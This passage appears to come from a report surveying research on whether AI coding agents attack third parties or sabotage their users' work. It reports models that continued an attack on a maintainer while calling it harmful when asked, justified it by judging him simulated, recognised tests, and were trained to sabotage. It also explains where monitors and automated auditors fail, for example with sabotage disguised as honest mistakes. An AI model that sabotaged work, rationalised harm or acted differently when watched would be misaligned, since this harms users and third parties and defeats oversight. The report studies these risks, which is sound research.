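| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

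The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack more often where attacks are easier.

The low rates for newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the models may have become better behaved or better at recognising a test. Mythos 5's reasoning considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer models' reasoning did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's rate is uncertain for a related reason, since its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 percent of runs.

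The researchers also recreated the original incident and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they described the attack as harmful.

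A model's good answers about what is permissible are therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. Sun and colleagues found a milder gap between answers and behaviour in agents that copied flaws from nearby code and recognised them only when questioned.

Reading a model's reasoning won't catch every planted flaw. Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications can make bad actions harder for a monitor to catch. Research on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they might be working against their users, has found that monitors detect many attempts to sabotage code but aren't reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

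### Do models sabotage their users' work unprompted?

An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage their own assignments. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, in a simulation based on Claude Code. It had to help change or monitor an AI model, often itself, in ways it might object to. One task was to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. Every scenario gave the model being tested opportunities to do the job badly on purpose.

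The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people read some of those and judged every one they read to be a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help, but a supervisor can see a refusal.

This is some evidence against a general tendency to sabotage, but it applies only indirectly to security regressions. The scenarios concerned safety research, and Souly and colleagues list code sabotage among the risks they didn't test. Because they had no confirmed case of sabotage, they also had difficulty tuning the grader and can't show what share of real sabotage it would find.

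When asked, the models could also tell the sabotage scenarios from real use fairly well, mainly because the tasks were sensitive. On ordinary coding tasks, most did no better than chance. Without being asked, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases when it answered directly and 36.3 percent when it reasoned first. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7 and 17.1 percent. A model that sabotaged code only when confident of escaping detection could have passed these tests.

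Researchers can make up for the lack of confirmed cases by creating some. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work done for Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. They tested whether a shortened version of the company's usual pre-release audit could tell the five apart. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 simulated conversations with the models, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to examine the results.

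The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening by tossing a coin for each. The automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A team that looks only at an agent's average score could miss rare sabotage in the same way.

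The harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the test harder than a normal audit in one way. More importantly, though, the saboteurs were easy to detect because they hadn't been trained to conceal what they were doing. Some of their actions, such as deleting data, had no innocent explanation. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. An auditor might have to compare a model's average performance with what it should be capable of, and the researchers haven't seen their automated auditor do this effectively. When a model graded the answers for small flaws that might indicate sabotage, it also found some in the work of the harmless versions.

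In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by an earlier model was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer models, including Mythos 5. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and its list of limitations includes the possibility that this is wrong.

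METR was more critical of the August report. In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

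The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change. Their main reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable. The review also concerns catastrophes. A single planted flaw in one company's access checks would usually fall far short of that, so such flaws could go unnoticed even if the risk of catastrophe is low.
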